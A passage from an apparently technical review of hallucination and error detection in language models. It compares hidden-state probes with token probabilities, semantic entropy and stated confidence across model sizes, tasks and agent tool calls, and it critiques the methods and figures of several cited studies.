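The version of the detector that reads the answer outperformed semantic entropy in all 12 combinations of three models and four question sets, and the question-only version did so in 11. This is good evidence that hidden states can support a better monitor than repeated sampling, with much less computation per answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues did not compare the detector with token probabilities, P(True) or stated confidence, so it is unknown how much better it is than these output signals, which take less computation than repeated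 sampling.

The question-only detector may succeed partly by recognizing questions that are harder for almost any model, rather than by detecting the model's own doubt. A classifier that read only the text of the question might learn to do the same, but the paper does not include one as a control.

Comparing layers gives more direct evidence for the idea behind *DRIFT*. On WebQuestions, the detector's AUROC peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then gradually declined. It also peaked before the last layers in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 4B. This fits the claim that the last layers discard information about confidence, though the decline is modest and isn't evidence about larger models.

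The paper also proposes sending doubtful questions to a stronger model. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, setting aside the 20% of questions with the lowest scores raised accuracy on the rest from 85.7% to 91.6%. These figures are hard to rely on, because elsewhere the paper reports 56.7% accuracy for the same model on the same question set.

### The test on three model sizes

Bhatnagar and colleagues tested their hypothesis about size on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, training detectors for WebQuestions and MMLU-Pro. As model size increased, AUROC stayed about the same on WebQuestions and improved on MMLU-Pro. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve improved on both datasets, with a gain of 12.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro between the smallest and largest models. They took both trends as confirmation of their hypothesis.

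The second measure rises whenever the model becomes more accurate. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 36.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. If a larger model answered 50% correctly, the area would grow by 13 points with a detector that ranked answers at random, and by 11 points with one that ranked them perfectly. The paper doesn't give the larger models' accuracy, but a gain of this size could come entirely from more correct answers.

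The AUROCs improved on one of the two datasets. Even a clear improvement on both would show only that hidden states had become easier to read, not that the output signal had become worse, because the size test includes no output signal. The output may well have improved too. For example, Qwen2.5's stated confidence ranked its answers better at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

### Both signals in one model family

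In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) come closer to the comparison that *DRIFT* lacks. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models, including four sizes of Pythia, a family of models pretrained on the same text. They scored each answer with a linear probe and output confidence, a length-normalised product of the token probabilities. The table shows the results for Pythia.

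| Pythia parameters | 160M | 410M | 1.4B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 21% | 33% | 44% |
| AUROC, output confidence | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Output confidence got better with each increase in model size, although the last improvement is well within the margin of error. The probe did worse than output confidence from 410 million parameters upwards, and its largest deficit was in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives that deficit as 0.157, but the scores in its results differ by 0.101. Output confidence also did better than the probe in GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if the gap between what hidden states reveal and what the output reveals widened as models grew.

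However, the probe may have had too little training data. Roy and colleagues trained on about 400 answers at a time, while the hidden states of Pythia 6.9B contain 4,096 numbers per token. They first compressed the states to fewer than 200 numbers, which helps, but a larger model's probe could still benefit more from extra labels than a smaller model's.

Results on Qwen2.5-7B show how much a probe's training matters, because both studies tested the model on questions from the same trivia collection. Roy and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.67, and the *DRIFT* detector had 0.94. The output signals were much closer, at 0.75 for output confidence and 0.78 for semantic entropy. *DRIFT* had about 31,000 labelled trivia answers from this model, and its detector read every token of the question and answer. An operator may therefore do better with token probabilities if it has a few hundred labels,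 and with a probe if it has tens of thousands.

Even a weak probe can be useful because it works before the model produces any answer tokens, when there is no output confidence to measure. At the end of the question, Roy and colleagues' probe scored 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 for Pythia 1.4B.

### How much of a probe's score is ordinary confidence

A probe may largely repeat what the token probabilities already show. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured this overlap by having probes predict a model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, so an "error" here is a bad prediction by the model, not a false statement.

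Carmichael measured the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, then removed the part explained by the maximum token probability and the overall size of the hidden state. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.29. Across 14 models from six families, this adjustment removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range from 44% to 76%. Most of what these probes detected was therefore available from the output.

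The output also explains part of the remaining correlation. For the smallest GPT-2, also controlling for the entropy of the next-token distribution lowered the correlation to 0.21. In a stricter test, Carmichael trained a small network to predict loss from the last layer and removed whatever it could explain, which left about half of the 0.29. This half comes closest to what Bhatnagar and colleagues have in mind, since it is present in a middle layer but the network could not recover it from the last one.

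The strict test also covers the family used for the size test in *DRIFT*.

| Qwen2.5 parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After removing output confidence | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| After also removing the last-layer prediction | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The amount of information found only in the middle layers rises between the two smallest models and then levels off or declines slightly. If larger Qwen2.5 models had more hidden information about their errors, the values in the bottom row should keep rising. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis for factual errors, because predicting the next word of Wikipedia is a different task from knowing whether a factual answer is right. But it is a closer test of a growing gap than the one in *DRIFT*, because it accounts for the output at every size.

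Other families show abrupt changes instead of a trend. In Llama, the correlation left after removing output confidence was 0.29 at 1 billion parameters and 0.09 at both 3 and 8 billion. Among the eight sizes of Pythia, it was about 0.1 in the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. It was between 0.21 and 0.38 in the rest, including the 1-billion-parameter model, which falls between those two in size. The two low-scoring models both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 attention heads, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters.

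A model's design alone doesn't determine its score. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and hidden states of the same width, but Mistral scored 0.31 and Llama 0.09. In Pythia 1.4B, the correlation was 0.31 early in training, then fell, recovered to 0.21 and ended at 0.11, while the model's predictions kept improving. A score from the final checkpoint may therefore partly reflect when training stopped. However, a second 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a version of the text without duplicates, ended at 0.10, which makes it less likely that the first model's low final score was pure chance.

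### One in eight errors

Carmichael also measured how many errors a probe could catch that output confidence would miss. Carmichael applied probes trained on Wikipedia text, without further training, to three instruction-tuned models answering reading, medical and general questions. The probe and output confidence each flagged 20% of the answers. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors were flagged only by the probe.

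A second monitor will catch some extra errors even if it flags answers at random. If output confidence catches 35% of errors, a random monitor that flags 20% of answers will catch 20% of the other 65%, which is 13% of all errors. Carmichael calculated this random rate, 13.0%, for the smallest GPT-2 predicting text, where the probe reached 14.9%. The paper has no random baseline for the question-answering tasks, but the results on those tasks look similar to what random flagging would give.

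The two monitors together also flag more answers than either does alone. An operator could instead put the same effort into checking the answers with the next-lowest output confidence, and Carmichael found that confidence was the more precise signal at every rate tested. On TruthfulQA, the probe did little or no better than chance at picking out falsehoods that the models stated with high confidence, which are the errors an operator would most want it to catch (AUROCs of 0.50, 0.57 and 0.56).

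### Tool calls that look normal

The advantage of hidden states over the output is much larger when an AI agent uses other software. The agent sends a tool call, a structured request such as a bank transfer with an account number and an amount. A wrong call can run before anyone reads it. In *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and counted a call as wrong if it did not match the reference call.

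According to the abstract, token probabilities and agreement among five samples scored 0.51 to 0.62 across seven models. The paper's results for these signals cover only five models, and the scores vary more widely. The table gives the AUROCs when low confidence counts as a warning.

| Model | Token probabilities | Agreement among samples | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
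| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Two of the output scores are well below 0.5. Gemma's samples agreed more often when the call was wrong, and Phi-4 gave wrong calls higher probabilities than correct ones. The paper reports these two results with the scoring reversed, as 0.82 and 0.66. A monitor could use the reversed scores only if its operator already had labelled calls that showed which direction was right.

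The probe is trained on labelled calls and reads the hidden states at eight layers for the function name, the arguments and the closing mark of the call. Training on labels does not obviously explain so large a lead, but a trained classifier that read only the text of the call would be a better comparison. The researchers also counted unparseable replies as wrong calls. A format check would catch those without using hidden states, so the probe's advantage on well-formed calls may be smaller.

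Between the two Llama models, the probe's lead over token probabilities fell from 0.41 at 1 billion parameters to 0.33 at 3 billion, because the output signal improved more than the probe did. The test sets contained only about 110 to 150 calls per model, so this is weak evidence that the gap narrows as models grow.

Noël and colleagues separately tested the effect of size on three Llama models, again without output signals. The hidden-state probe scored 0.89, 0.92 and 0.92 at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The score of a detector based on attention, which is how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, rose from 0.57 to 0.84. Size was not the only difference between the models, though the researchers attribute this rise to scale alone. The 8-billion-parameter model belongs to an earlier release, and they compressed its weights to fit their hardware. Each test set had about 65 calls.

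### Internal accuracy and stated confidence

Stated confidence leaves out more of a model's internal information than token probabilities seem to. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B before post-training, the first probe's score correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt did not mention confidence.

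They then compared the directions of the two probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01, so the probes' directions were almost unrelated.

Directions at right angles don't prove that the two quantities are unrelated. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, one probe could use the first and the other the second, and their scores would match even though their directions were at right angles. The models' behaviour gives more practical evidence of a disconnect. On competition mathematics, the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 for Mistral 7B and 0.36 for Qwen2.5-7B.

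The prompt also changed the relationship between confidence and accuracy in the hidden states. Miao and Ungar measured how hidden states differed between high and low stated confidence, and between high and low accuracy, then compared the directions of the two differences. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the similarity reached 0.26. When it asked for both confidence and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", though the prompt told the model to give its confidence before solving the problem. An operator can avoid the effect by asking for confidence in a separate request.

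Their correction uses the accuracy probe to estimate the right confidence for each question, then adds a vector to the hidden states so that the model writes a confidence close to that estimate. The calibration error fell to 0.04 for Llama, 0.03 for Mistral and 0.11 for Qwen. The correction is useful if users need to see the confidence in the reply, but an operator who only wants to monitor the model could use the probe's estimate directly.

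These experiments show a gap at 7 to 8 billion parameters but don't test whether the gap changes with model size. Stated confidence ranks errors better in some larger models, so the gap could narrow even if the internal signal also improves.

### Probes on models with up to 70 billion parameters

The broadest study of probes across model sizes is *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026). They tested 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on true and false responses to the same prompts. The table shows the AUROC of a linear probe on the best layer of each instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model.

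| Qwen2.5 parameters | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Dialogue with false replies (HaluEval) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Dialogue based on a document (FaithDial) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Probe scores on TruthfulQA rise similarly for Llama, from 0.89 at 1 billion parameters to 0.98 at 70 billion. Probes applied to pre-written text therefore tend to improve with model size, although most of the gain comes among the smaller models.

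In this test, each model read a finished response that it had not written, and the probe classified the response as true or false. A larger model encodes more facts, so its hidden states can distinguish more true statements from false ones. When a model writes a factual error itself, its hidden states have often already failed to make that distinction.

In a small trial on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues took the direction that separated true from false prewritten responses and tested it on 817 answers the model had written itself. The AUROC was 0.48, about chance, while a probe on the prewritten responses scored 0.94. The rise with model size in their main results therefore doesn't show that models' own mistakes become easier to detect as models grow.

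The comparison between probes and output signals covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probe averaged 0.95, compared with 0.66 for P(True) and 0.64 for stated confidence. That lead is large, but results from one size range can't show whether it grows with model size.

### New kinds of data

A probe can score well by learning something about its training data that is unrelated to truth, such as which type of task an answer came from. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on supplied documents. It covers question answering, summaries, and descriptions written from structured data. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the descriptions contained a fabrication, compared with about half of the other answers.

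A rule that flagged every description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. Two published detectors that read hidden states scored 0.70 and 0.71 on the same test, and a third that also uses attention scored between 0.73 and 0.75. A linear probe identified the structured-data task perfectly from the hidden states. The detectors may therefore have learned mainly to recognize which task the model was doing.

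The researchers' own linear probe scored 0.80 on RAGTruth but only 0.51 on answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The other detectors also did little better than chance on the SQuAD answers, and most did little better than chance when the researchers trained them on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another.

Bhatnagar and colleagues report much better transfer. When they trained the *DRIFT* detector on one of their four question sets and tested it on another, most question-only scores were between 0.72 and 0.88, and scores with the answer included were between 0.75 and 0.93. All four sets contain factual questions with no accompanying document, and GPT-4o labelled them all in the same way. A detector that has learned to recognise missing knowledge should transfer between such sets, but there is no reason to expect it to detect when a summary contradicts its source.

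Lee and colleagues found that the directions separating true from false text were almost unrelated across their three datasets, with an average similarity of 0.12. Between two halves of TruthfulQA with different topics, the similarity was 0.85. The researchers suggest that different kinds of fabrication leave different traces. Probes on Mistral 7B averaged 0.70 after training with 500 labelled examples from a new dataset, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on that dataset.

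The tool-call probes had mixed results on a second benchmark, where each request involved several calls. The hidden-state probe's score dropped from 0.95 to 0.90 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.85 to 0.68 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Output signals also vary between kinds of question, as the earlier sections show, but most don't need training on each kind first. An operator who uses a probe should test it on labelled answers from the actual task, and repeat the test when the users or their questions change. The labels also limit what the probe can learn. If GPT-4o labels a popular misconception as true, the probe learns to treat it as true.

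A probe also works only for the model it was trained on, because the same position in the hidden state can mean different things in different models. Only the developer of a closed model can read its hidden states. An outsider can run the closed model's text through an open model and probe that model instead, as Tan and colleagues did. This provides a second assessment of the text, but it doesn't show what the closed model computed while writing it.
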